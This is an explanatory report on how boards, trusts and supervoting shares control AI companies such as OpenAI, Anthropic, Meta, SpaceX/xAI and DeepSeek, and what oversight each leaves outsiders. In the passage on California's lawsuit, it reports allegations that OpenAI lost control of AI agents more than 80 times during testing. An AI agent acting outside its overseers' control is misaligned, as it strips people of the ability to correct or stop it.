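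The Foundation's power to dismiss directors is only as independent as the people who hold it. Not For Private Gain argues that if most of them are loyal to the company first, Class N will mainly protect them from large stockholders such as Microsoft. Investors could do little about such capture by insiders. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, call OpenAI's guardians "fully insulated" because investors have no termination clause to use against them. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* says the Foundation's directors largely defer to Altman.

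California's memorandum requires a majority of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent, meaning they are not managers and have no relationship that could compromise their judgment. OpenAI Group's board decides who qualifies. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, and Taylor runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner. The critics' *OpenAI Report Card* adds that Altman and the director Adam D'Angelo held personal stakes in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum. The 2019 rule that kept most directors from holding stakes in the partnership would not have covered these ties either.

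The two states also required OpenAI to appoint, within one year, a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI met this requirement seven weeks before the deadline, on September 9, 2026, when the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the Safety and Security Committee. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano 2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

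His appointment did not reduce the overlap between the boards. The California Attorney General's memorandum refers to "at least one current NFP director" (NFP is the nonprofit), and OpenAI had written that a second director would "transition" to serving only the Foundation. Both suggest that an existing director would leave OpenAI Group's board. OpenAI appointed a new person instead, which fits Delaware's simpler condition that two Foundation directors not sit on the Group's board. With Vélez and Vince, the number of the Foundation's 11 directors who were on both boards rose from seven to nine.

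### The Foundation's freedom to give up control

All Class N rights last only while the Foundation keeps the share. Under the memorandum, the Foundation's board decides whether to give it up. Investors cannot force the board to do so, but they can offer money for the share or refuse to fund the company until the board agrees. If the board still acts by simple majority, six votes would be enough to give up the share, and nine of its members also have duties to OpenAI Group.

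The directors would have to justify the surrender as good for the mission, because they owe their duties to the charity and its public beneficiaries. They must also give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before consenting to any of the following:

- a change of control of OpenAI Group;
- a change to its mission;
- a charter amendment that removes the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors or materially reduces the rights of Class N;
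- a move of either headquarters out of California.

Giving up Class N would almost certainly count as a change of control. The attorney general can hire experts to review the proposal at the Foundation's expense, and an incomplete notice does not start the notice period. But the memorandum only entitles him to notice and does not let him veto the change. To stop the directors, he would have to persuade a court, probably within three weeks, that they were breaching their duties or the agreement.

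### A year of enforcement

Delaware's conditions are in a statement of no objection, in which Jennings agreed not to oppose the restructuring. They largely match California's. Disputes over the California memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Neither side can end that agreement alone, but a later attorney general could agree with OpenAI to end it.

In November 2025 Not For Private Gain called the outcome "inherently contrary" to the charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the 2024 plan. It thought the attorneys general might oversee OpenAI more actively because they now had specific terms to check and regular meetings where they could ask about them. Its September 2026 review rated OpenAI on 20 commitments. Christiano's appointment later settled one of them.

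| Rating by Not For Private Gain | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | Foundation holds Class N; committee can halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Six approvals; 21-day notice; meetings with officials |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers |
| Uncertain | 1 | Board committees made up of independent directors |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Mission-only rule on safety; resources for the Foundation; independent majority |
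| To be determined | 2 | Second Foundation-only director; first annual report on the mission |

The eight presumptions matter as much as the three possible breaches, because nobody outside OpenAI and the two states' offices can tell whether the meetings took place or whether the committee's contract is still in force. The ratings come from critics of the restructuring, but they credited OpenAI where they could find evidence.

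California Attorney General Bonta sued the Foundation and OpenAI Group on November 16, 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses them of misleading the public and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The claims rest on state unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which Bonta could also have used against a company not controlled by a charity. He seeks court-ordered changes, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

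The memorandum promised Bonta's office quarterly meetings with senior managers and "timely information" about the company's operations. Yet the complaint alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If these allegations are right, the state did not learn what it most needed to know from the meetings.

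OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Delaware has also served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*), so both states have shown that they will act, although they did so only after the hack.

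### Class N and the stock market

OpenAI submitted a confidential draft filing for a stock-market listing in June 2026 but said it had not decided when to go ahead (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). The public therefore cannot read what OpenAI tells future stockholders about Class N or the mission-only rule. Bracy and Aguilar's coalition, EyesOnOpenAI, has asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to pause the listing or make it conditional on full disclosure of the related risks. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that both Class N and the safety committee's contract will remain in force after the listing.

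A stock market listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control. OpenAI would apparently need the Foundation's written approval to sell the public new shares that carry a vote on directors, since the Class B exception covers shares issued in acquisitions but not shares sold for cash. Underwriters or large investors might still ask for weaker Class N rights to help the sale succeed. The Foundation's directors could agree, but they would have to tell California's attorney general three weeks before doing so.

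## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders set up a company that investors could own, and later gave the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust the right to choose most of its board. The trustees are outsiders with no financial stake in Anthropic, and their power comes from a special class of share called Class T. They gained the right to a majority of the board in November 2024 but filled their seats late. By early October 2026, their appointees had outnumbered the other directors for only 38 days. Stockholders also kept a way to end the trustees' powers, and for years Anthropic published only part of the terms for doing so.

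### From a committee to a trust

Seven people who had worked at OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) lists them as Dario Amodei, now chief executive, Daniela Amodei, now president, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. They made the company a public benefit corporation, which could sell stock from the start, instead of putting a charity above it as OpenAI's founders had done. The 2021 charter gave the company's purpose as developing AI for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement", as the programmer Willison (2026) noted. Anthropic later changed the stated purpose to the long-term benefit of humanity.

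Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that PBC status still left the directors answerable only to stockholders, and that companies often pay directors in stock. Anthropic expected AI to have unusually large externalities, meaning costs or benefits for people who took no part in a transaction. For example, a hospital that buys access to a model can negotiate the terms, but a patient at another hospital has no say in them, even if criminals use the same model to attack that hospital. Anthropic wanted most of its directors to answer to someone who would take such people into account.

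In 2021, the founders wrote an early version of the trust, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into the documents for their first large investment round, which raised $124 million. They did this before they needed billions, when Hart's theory suggests founders bargain best. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and Anthropic used the time to redesign it with outside lawyers.

### What Class T gives the trustees

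Anthropic amended its charter in May 2023, when it closed a $450 million investment round, and issued the trust new Class T shares, which let their holder elect and remove a set number of directors. The trustees would start with one of the five board seats, then get a second and finally a third, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped draft the plan as Anthropic's outside counsel. The amendment also gave investors in that round and later rounds a seat of their own.

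The charter increased the trustees' power as time passed or as Anthropic raised money, whichever came first. They would gain their third board seat on May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion. Anthropic raised the money quickly, so the trustees became entitled to two seats in July 2024 and three that November. Anthropic started gradually because, in its view, a young company works best with few people to consult, and its effects on society increase as it grows. New investors usually gain influence when a company needs their money, but the funding trigger meant that a large investment also brought the trustees closer to a majority.

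A purpose trust holds the Class T stock, and the trust has the same purpose as the company. The trustees must therefore see that Anthropic combines profit with its mission and with the interests of the people it affects. The trust's published terms contain nothing like OpenAI Group's mission-only rule on safety. A trustee who gave no weight to profit might breach those terms.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a search that took a year:

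- Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute;
- Kanika Bahl, head of the charity Evidence Action;
- Neil Buddy Shah, head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who chairs the trust;
- Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend;
- Zach Robinson, then interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US.

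The trustees elect their successors to one-year terms. They must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about new trustees, but they make the choice themselves. Morley and colleagues defend the short terms because they let trustees reassess one another often. Short terms make it easier to replace an idle trustee, but a majority could also use them to remove a trustee who resists it.

A separate agreement lets the trustees request any information or resources they reasonably need. Anthropic can refuse for reasons such as keeping customers' data confidential or avoiding a clearly unreasonable amount of work. Under its scaling policy, its rules for handling dangerous AI capabilities, Anthropic has also consulted the trustees on changes to the policy and sent them reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before releasing it. These reports matter because the trustees do not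 sit on the company's board and have few other ways to learn what is happening inside it.

### The seats the trustees were slow to fill

The trustees had their powers well before they used them. The table shows each director they are thought to have appointed.

| Director | Appointment | When the trustees could have acted |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Kreps, software executive | May 2024 | Planned for September 2023 |
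| Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix | May 2025 | Second seat available from July 2024 |
| Chris Liddell, former Microsoft finance chief | February 13, 2026 | Third seat available from November 2024 |
| Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis | April 14, 2026 | Fourth seat came with the enlarged board |

The board had grown from five seats to seven by the time Narasimhan joined. Anthropic announced that his appointment gave directors appointed by the trust a majority. This met the company's 2023 promise of a majority within four years, but came 17 months after the trustees could have had one.

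Liddell's place in the table is an inference, because Anthropic did not announce who had appointed him. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, first took the April announcement to mean that the trust had chosen Liddell, then decided it was more likely that Anthropic was counting Daniela Amodei as a trust appointee. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), by a pseudonymous forum writer, assigns both Amodeis to the common stockholders and concludes that Liddell must hold a trust seat. If Kingston's second reading is correct, the majority includes Anthropic's own president and is much less independent of management.

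Kreps resigned on May 22, 2026, 38 days after the trust's directors became a majority. His seat was still empty on October 7, when loops listed the board:

- the common stockholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei;
- the investors with voting preferred stock, a class that ranks ahead of common stock for payment, had elected Yasmin Razavi;
- the trustees had elected Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan, and could fill the vacant seat.

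Each side therefore had three votes. The charter gives the chief executive an extra vote in a tie if he is a director and has no conflict of interest. Dario Amodei could therefore have cast the deciding vote if the board had split evenly over whether to release a model. The trustees could have ended the even division at any time by electing a fourth director, and neither the founders nor the investors had a published right to stop them.

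Earlier versions of the charter allowed certain decisions to require the approval of either the investors' director or 61% of all directors. Even a full set of trust appointees could not have made those decisions alone, because three directors out of five are 60% and four out of seven are 57%. The decisions were listed in an investors' agreement that Anthropic had not published, so outsiders could not tell whether they included dismissing the chief executive. Loops found no such rule in the charter of September 2026, but thought that the investors' agreement probably still gave the investors' director some powers.

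The trustees were also slow to fill vacancies. Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024, and the trust had replaced neither by June 2024. At one point in 2026 it was down to three trustees: Shah; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, who had joined in June. If trustees decide by simple majority, two of those three could have chosen most of Anthropic's board. Lichtenberg reported in October that the trust still had five places, with one empty and the fourth just taken by the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. It therefore seems unlikely that investors had used their supermajority to shrink the trust, a possibility Kingston raised.

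### Notice before a sale or a model transfer

Anthropic must notify the trustees before taking certain steps that could change the company or its business. It calls these rules "protective provisions", but the trustees only receive notice, whereas investors' protective provisions usually require consent. One rule covers the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, and loops suggests that this rule is meant to let the trust act through its directors. The board could do very little if it learned of the transfer only after the weights had left the company.

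Another rule covers any sale or transfer of stock that carries at least half of the total votes. From July 2024, Anthropic had to give the trustees five calendar days to intervene, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (Stein-Perlman, 2024). Stein-Perlman, who ran a project that tracked AI companies' safety practices, obtained the charter and its past versions from the State of Delaware. A buyer could build up a large block of votes in several purchases before the 50% rule applied. Stein-Perlman thought a 2% threshold might have been better, though he was unsure how much that would burden the company.

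Notice is most useful to trustees who already have a working majority on the board, because they can ask their directors to vote against a transfer and replace any who refuse. In the summer of 2026, they would first have had to find and elect a fourth director, possibly within days, or risk losing to the chief executive's extra vote. The OpenAI Foundation can veto a sale itself, so it does not depend on directors' votes in this way.

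### Who could end the trust's powers

Anthropic said in 2023 that stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent if a large enough majority agreed, and called this a failsafe. Fortune (2026) reported that Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's design to OpenAI's because of this failsafe. Anthropic did not announce how large the majority had to be, but Stein-Perlman found the thresholds in the charter. Stockholders could meet them in either of two ways.

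| Votes required | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate votes, all required** | | |
| Founders' voting common stock | Majority | 75% |
| Series A preferred stock, from the 2021 round | Majority | 50% |
| Other voting preferred stock | Majority | 75% |
| **Or one combined vote** | | |
| All general votes, leaving out Class T | 75% | 85% |

Outside investors could not win the separate votes without the founders. The seven founders held about 240 million shares each in October 2026, according to Lichtenberg. If they also held equal votes under the older charter, four of them could win the founders' vote until November 2025, and six were needed after that, because five out of seven is 71%, which was not enough. The Series A investors also had their own vote. They included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded work on AI risk, and were probably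 more attached to the mission than the funds that invested later.

Investors could in theory have won the combined vote against the founders' wishes, but it would have been difficult. After November 2025, anyone with more than 15% of the votes could block them. Lichtenberg's figures imply that the founders owned about 10% of all shares in October 2026. Their share of the votes was higher because Amazon and Google hold non-voting stock. They would therefore have needed only a few allies among employees or early investors to pass 15%. Stein-Perlman tried to work out who could reach the thresholds but gave up, because some shares from the same investment round carried votes and others did not. He tentatively concluded that the thresholds were "super reasonable".

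By his reading, changing the trust's rights in the charter also required the approval of at least 75% of the board, or six directors on a full board of seven. The three directors the trust had not appointed would have needed the votes of three of its four appointees, and the trustees could remove any appointee who seemed likely to vote with them. This makes the failsafe look almost unusable, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of it.

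The explanation may be that the real failsafe was in another document. Like the trustees at Tern, the holder of Class T could normally refuse a charter amendment that harmed its class. Loops found nothing in the September 2026 charter that let other stockholders override the trust. Class T could become ordinary stock only if the trustees and large majorities of several other classes agreed. The charter's thresholds would then be an extra protection for the trust rather than a way to override it. In 2024, Stein-Perlman had noticed a clause that suggested the same thing, but he distrusted his own reading of it.

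Morley and colleagues wrote that the charter, the trust agreement and the other main contracts all followed the same amendment process. The trustees could agree a change with the stockholders or, until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board, with the directors. A supermajority of stockholders could also act alone. If the charter did not allow this, the trust agreement probably did. For example, it could oblige the trustees to give up their share whenever enough stockholders voted for them to do so.

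As of October 7, 2026, Anthropic had not published the trust agreement or the voting agreement to which the trust is apparently a party. The trust agreement may contain the failsafe and further rules on choosing trustees. The voting agreement defines who counts as a founder, and loops warns that it might require the trustees to appoint directors in certain ways. Such a secret promise could matter more than any of the published thresholds.

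The trust agreement also lets Anthropic, and stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough, enforce the trust in court. Stein-Perlman first suspected that they could use this clause to undermine the trust. He later heard, but had not confirmed, that the clause was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the trustees broke the rules. Even so, the parties known to be able to sue are the company and its owners, who have more reason to complain if trustees neglect profit than if they neglect safety.

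### What changed when Anthropic went public

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, and the stock was trading by November 20, as Zinner reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). The founders and the trust kept control of the board. Anthropic had merged the trust's 1,000 Class T shares into one on September 17, with no change to their power. That share has no expiry date, no claim on profits, and no vote on general stockholder matters. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on those matters through a single Class F share, which also lets them elect the directors the trust does not choose. Together, the trustees and the founders can fill every seat, so investors no longer have one of their own.

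The listing also required a new way to count votes against the trust. The old thresholds depended on separate votes of preferred stock, which a company normally converts to common stock when it goes public. The new structure instead has a class of shares for employees. Anthropic says on the cover of its filing that it will issue this Class E stock to employees other than the co-founders. The shares have no economic rights and can vote only on "certain limited matters". According to Mowshowitz, who read the full filing, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

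If he is right, Anthropic has moved the power to end the trust from its founders and investors to its founders and staff. A fund that bought every share on public sale would still have only 49.9% of the general votes and could not abolish the trust against the founders' wishes. The trust is therefore better protected against a hostile buyer than in 2023, when a combined vote of 75% would have met the charter's threshold without any founder's agreement.

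The trust is less well protected against the founders. If they want to remove a board majority that has blocked them, the main obstacle is now Anthropic's employees. Staff may be a better check than investors in some ways, because they know more about the models and many joined Anthropic for its mission. A plan to abolish the trust would also be hard to keep quiet if it needed the support of a large workforce. But the founders run the company, and many employees own stock that would lose value if the trust delayed an important model. A founder who claimed that the trustees were ruining the company might find plenty of support among the staff.

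### Would the trustees win a dispute?

Before he obtained the charter, Stein-Perlman argued that the trust might be powerless because stockholders could change it on terms nobody outside the company had seen. Reading the charter reassured him only a little. He asked Anthropic to publish the trust agreement, or at least let someone he trusted read it in confidence and say whether it contained anything alarming.

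Morley and colleagues answer the worry about stockholders by arguing that the arrangement was so new that nobody knew how the trust would behave, so stockholders needed some protection against its mistakes. Anthropic also called the trust an experiment and wrote that it is rare to get something like this right on the first try. It made the required majority increase over time because it expected to learn from experience and expected the stakes to rise. This is a reasonable case for a termination clause, but it does not explain why the clause had to be secret, and secrecy makes it difficult for anyone else to judge the experiment.

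Critics also doubt that the trustees would challenge the company over safety. Mowshowitz calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Kingston thinks its members cover foreign policy and economic disruption fairly well but know less about the risk of losing control of AI, although Bernanke endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Stubbs, who joined later, advises the government on national security. Christiano, the only alignment specialist among the original five trustees, is no longer a trustee.

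Anthropic did not expect the trustees to intervene in ordinary commercial decisions, and its filing denies them authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI. Their role is to deal with extreme events. For example, Anthropic says they can make sure its leaders have reason to check future models for catastrophic risks before trying to be first to market.

If Dario Amodei wanted to release a model that the trustees considered dangerous, they could not forbid it themselves, whereas the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can forbid a release. The trustees would have to persuade the directors they appointed to vote against the release, or replace them with people who would. These directors would have a majority only if all their seats were filled. They could then block the model and, if necessary, dismiss Amodei as chief executive. This would take time and attention from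 trustees who are outsiders to the company. The founders could respond by asking the employees to help them overrule the trust.

The trustees have a clear advantage over most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors because they do not sit on the board they oversee. They also have little reason to fear ordinary stockholders, who cannot vote them out or choose their successors.

Mowshowitz expects the trust to matter most after the founders have gone. The Class F share ends once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the seven founders in it for 90 days, while Class T continues indefinitely. The trustees would then choose most of the board of a company with no controlling stockholder, and would still choose their own successors.

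## Supervoting shares and control by one founder

The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trustees can, at least on paper, replace most of the board that oversees the chief executive. Nobody has that power over Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, Elon Musk at SpaceX, which now owns xAI, or Liang Wenfeng at DeepSeek. Each controls most of the votes in his company. Supervoting shares give Zuckerberg and Musk their majorities, even though Zuckerberg owns less than a seventh of Meta's shares and Musk less than half of SpaceX's.

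### How little stock a founder needs

Suppose a founder owns a fraction s of a company's shares and each of her shares carries k votes, while everyone else's carry one. Her part of the total vote is

ks / (ks + 1 − s)

She has a majority when ks is larger than 1 − s, so s must be larger than 1/(k + 1). At ten votes a share, that is about 9.1%, so Ana needed only 91 of Tern's 1,000 shares. Some decisions require two-thirds of the votes, and for those she needs 2/(k + 2) of the stock.

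| Votes on each founder share | Stake needed for a majority | Stake needed for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 66.7% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 50% |
| 5 | 16.7% | 28.6% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 16.7% |
| 20 | 4.8% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 2.0% |

Issuing new shares weakens a founder's control only slowly when her shares carry extra votes. If she owns a fraction s of the stock, with k votes a share, and the company sells one-vote shares until it has m times as many shares as before, her stake falls to s/m. She keeps her majority of the votes as long as m is below s(k + 1). Ana, who owns 30% of Tern Labs with ten votes a share, can therefore let the number of shares more than triple. If each funding round gives new investors 20% of the enlarged company, she still has 52% of the votes after five rounds, with less than 10% of the stock, and loses her majority in the sixth. A founder who started with 60% of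 the stock at one vote a share would lose her majority in the first round.

A charter can slow this further. New investors may get shares with no vote at all, which dilute the founder's profits but not her control. Supervoting shares usually turn into ordinary ones when their owner sells them, so a founder who keeps hers gains votes relative to insiders who sell. (Anthropic's founders avoided dilution altogether by giving their single Class F share a fixed 50.1%.)

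A founder with few shares but many votes spends mostly other people's money. If Ana owned 10% of Tern and had it spend $100 million on a project that pleased only her, she would lose $10 million and the other stockholders $90 million. Her small stake would also make caution cheaper for her. If she held back a dangerous model that would have earned Tern $1 billion, she would give up only $100 million. Supervoting shares make both choices easier, so their effect depends heavily on what the founder wants.

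### Meta

Facebook created its ten-vote Class B shares in 2009, five years after Zuckerberg launched the site. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) shows that he controls 99.8% of them. With these and a few one-vote Class A shares, he controls about 13.5% of the company's stock and 60.8% of its votes. He could sell nearly a third of his stake and keep a majority of the votes. If he sold nothing, Meta could issue new one-vote shares equal to 48% of its present stock before he lost that majority.

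In 2016 Facebook proposed nonvoting Class C shares, which would have let Zuckerberg give away far more of his wealth without losing control. Stockholders sued, and the company dropped the plan in 2017.

A proposal listed in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, from a database run by a network of responsible investors, asked Meta's board to phase out the extra votes that give Zuckerberg control, ideally within seven years. It won 26.5% of the vote in 2026, according to *Meta AGM Results*. Other stockholders probably supported it by a wide margin. If Zuckerberg voted all his shares against it, at least two-thirds of the other votes cast were in favor. The proposal's sponsors put outside support at 84% in 2024, according to PRI. Even unanimous outside support would have failed, because the other stockholders have only 39.2% of the votes.

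Meta's board opposed the proposal, arguing that the share structure lets directors and managers focus on the long term. It also pointed to its independent oversight, and the company counts eleven of its twelve director nominees as independent of management. But all eleven need Zuckerberg's votes to keep their seats. They can question his plans for what Meta calls "personal superintelligence" and could in principle dismiss him as chief executive, but he could then replace them.

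### xAI and SpaceX

Musk registered xAI in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a PBC. CNBC reported in August 2025, citing state records, that xAI had given up that status by May 2024. That spring, Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its founding mission. The episode shows how little a benefit purpose restrains a company once its controlling stockholder no longer wants that purpose. xAI's division of votes in those years is not public.

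xAI acquired X, Musk's social media company, in March 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, filed on June 3, 2026 for its stock-market listing, treats both deals as mergers between companies under common control. xAI's models now belong to SpaceX, a Texas corporation whose charter Musk could shape before the public bought any shares.

According to the filing, Musk would have about 82.4% of the votes after the listing. He holds about 46% of the shares, most of them Class B shares with ten votes each. That alone would give him control, but the charter adds three other protections:

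- Class B holders, voting separately, elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, as long as a single Class B share exists. On a board of eight, that means five.
- Only a majority of the Class B votes can remove Musk as chief executive, as chairman or from the board.
- Class B holders must separately approve certain mergers and sales, and any charter amendment that changes their rights.

The last of these is a founder veto. It lets Musk block a change but not force one, and he would keep it even if he lost his overall voting majority. The rule on his removal is much rarer. Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor, called it "not common" in the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*. A founder with most of the votes can normally replace a board that turns against him, but the board could dismiss him first, which SpaceX's directors cannot do to Musk. According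 to Fortune (2026), officials who oversee public pension funds in California and New York objected that "as a mathematical matter" Musk would have to vote against himself to be removed.

The 51% rule also makes the 9.1% threshold irrelevant. To choose most of the board, Musk needs only a majority of Class B shares, and everyone else holds about 477 million of those, or 3.6% of the company's stock. In early 2026 the board granted him 1.3 billion restricted Class B shares, which he can vote now but will fully own only if SpaceX meets certain targets, including, for 1 billion of the shares, a Mars colony of at least a million people. These restricted shares carry a fifth of SpaceX's votes and outnumber other people's Class B shares by nearly three to one. Musk could therefore sell all his other shares and still choose most of the directors, as long as he remained employed and kept the award.

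The charter sets no date for the Class B shares' extra votes to expire. The shares lose those votes when a holder sells them, but not when they pass to family members or certain trusts, so Musk's heirs could inherit control. The CII (2026), a council of large institutional investors, objected to both the ten-vote shares and the separate right to elect directors.

Other stockholders will find it hard to challenge Musk in court. SpaceX's bylaws require anyone who sues on the company's behalf to hold 3% of its shares, worth about $53 billion at the listing price. Antonio Gracias, whose investment funds hold 3.9%, meets that threshold, but he is a SpaceX director. The bylaws also rule out class actions and jury trials. The charter lets Musk own businesses that compete with SpaceX, so he could develop a rival AI system elsewhere without breaching the charter.

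### Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence

Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, reportedly negotiated control over board decisions at her new company, Thinking Machines Lab. In spring 2025 the company was raising $2 billion at a $10 billion valuation in a round led by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. Palazzolo and Mascarenhas reported in *Thinking Machines Lab CEO Has Unusual Control in Andreessen-Led Deal* that the terms gave her board vote the weight of all the other directors' votes combined, plus one.

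On a board with n other directors, Murati would have n + 1 votes out of 2n + 1, which is always a majority. With four other directors she would have five votes of nine, and if investors added four more she would have nine of seventeen. Her directors could never outvote her, whereas Zuckerberg has to replace directors who outvote him, which takes time and attracts attention. Fortune (2025) judged her control tighter than that of founders with supervoting shares, though it noted that she might choose not to vote.

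Unlike supervoting shares, Murati's weighted board vote belongs to her as a director, so anyone who can remove her from the board can end it. She therefore also needs protection against removal by stockholders, and Wikipedia's *Thinking Machines Lab* says that the founding shareholders' votes carry extra weight. If the company follows Delaware law, a court could still review deals in which she has a personal interest.

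Murati obtained these terms when the company was only about seven months old, which fits Hart's account of when founders bargain best. But the report described a deal still under negotiation. The final charter terms are not public, nor are any concessions she may have made to later investors. Her board vote also could not stop colleagues from leaving. Kahn and Goldman (2026) reported that three members of the founding team left in January 2026 to return to OpenAI.

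Even less is known about Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Wikipedia's *Safe Superintelligence Inc* lists Sutskever as chief executive. By February 2025 he was raising more than $1 billion at a valuation above $30 billion, according to *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever’s new AI startup* (Nolan, 2025). The company has not said publicly who can remove Sutskever, how it divides votes among its founders and investors, or whether anyone outside the company can block a release.

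Those gaps are striking because Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman in 2023 and had warned Musk in 2017 against relying on a founder's good intentions. The same warning applies to his own company, Safe Superintelligence, whose name and stated mission are promises about what it will build but place no legal limit on who directs it.

### DeepSeek

Liang Wenfeng controls DeepSeek without supervoting shares. Until April 2026, he held 1% of the Chinese company in his own name and most of his interest indirectly. That month, shortly before its first outside funding round, DeepSeek increased its registered capital by 5 million yuan. Liang contributed all of it, which raised his direct stake to 34%, according to DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek lifts capital by 50%, founder secures veto stake*. Chinese company law requires two-thirds of the votes to amend a company's charter, increase its capital or merge it,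 so a 34% stake is enough to block any of these.

Investors in DeepSeek's first round, which raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), had to put their money into a limited partnership that Liang manages. They received no votes and could not sell for five years, according to Reuters' *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure*, which relayed a report by The Information that Reuters could not verify. A state AI fund was the only exception.

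DeepSeek appears to have used the same design in its second round, which reportedly raised about 105.5 billion yuan. Company records from November 2026 show 31 investors, including Tencent and funds of the battery maker CATL, joining a partnership called Hangzhou Chengyan. *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (刘, 2026) points out that Liang owns 99% of the company that serves as its managing partner. *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (智东西, 2026) reports that the partnership holds 17.265% of DeepSeek and that Liang's company contributed only 0.0001% of the partnership's registered capital.

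That contribution is about 3,400 yuan, or roughly $500, and it lets Liang direct a block of DeepSeek worth about 106 billion yuan at the reported valuation of 615.5 billion yuan. Supervoting shares with any realistic number of votes per share would not separate control from money so completely. The investors are in much the same position as the limited partners in OpenAI's 2019 partnership, except that a founder with a large personal stake is in charge instead of a charity.

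IT之家 calculated in *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) that Liang's direct and indirect stake after the round was about 67.42%. This is just above two-thirds, so he could pass the largest decisions as well as block them. His tiny share of the new partnership's capital suggests that the figure leaves out the partnership's holding. If so, he directs almost 85% of the votes.

DeepSeek has not confirmed the terms, and the partnership agreements are not public. The agreements might let a large majority of the investors replace Liang's company as manager, or require their consent to some decisions. A stock-market listing could also change the arrangement. 刘 cites market reports that DeepSeek plans to apply at the end of 2026 and list in 2027.

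### How companies with unequal votes perform

Founders are getting these terms more often. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, found that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in 2025, 15 had more than one class. His data, which Lichtenberg reports, also show that since 1980, technology companies with several share classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points.

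This is evidence against the view that investors always lose when founders keep control, but it does not show that unequal votes caused the high returns. Founders of unusually promising companies can demand better terms, so the companies with supervoting shares may have been stronger from the start. Three years is also too short to show what happens once a founder's judgment declines or her stake shrinks.

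In *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (2009), Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie studied private benefits directly by comparing American dual-class companies by the gap between insiders' voting rights and cash-flow rights. Where the gap was wider, chief executives earned more and companies more often made acquisitions that destroyed value. Outside stockholders also placed a lower value on each dollar of cash the company held, presumably because they expected insiders to waste some of it. This pattern is consistent with founders spending other people's money more freely as their own stake falls, but founders who want that freedom may also be more likely to ask for a wide gap.

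In *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste compared American dual-class companies, as they aged, with similar companies that had one share class. The dual-class companies were worth more when they went public, but the advantage disappeared within roughly six to nine years. The gap between founders' votes and their stakes tended to widen over the same period. Their result is compatible with Ritter's because his three-year returns cover the period when dual-class companies look best.

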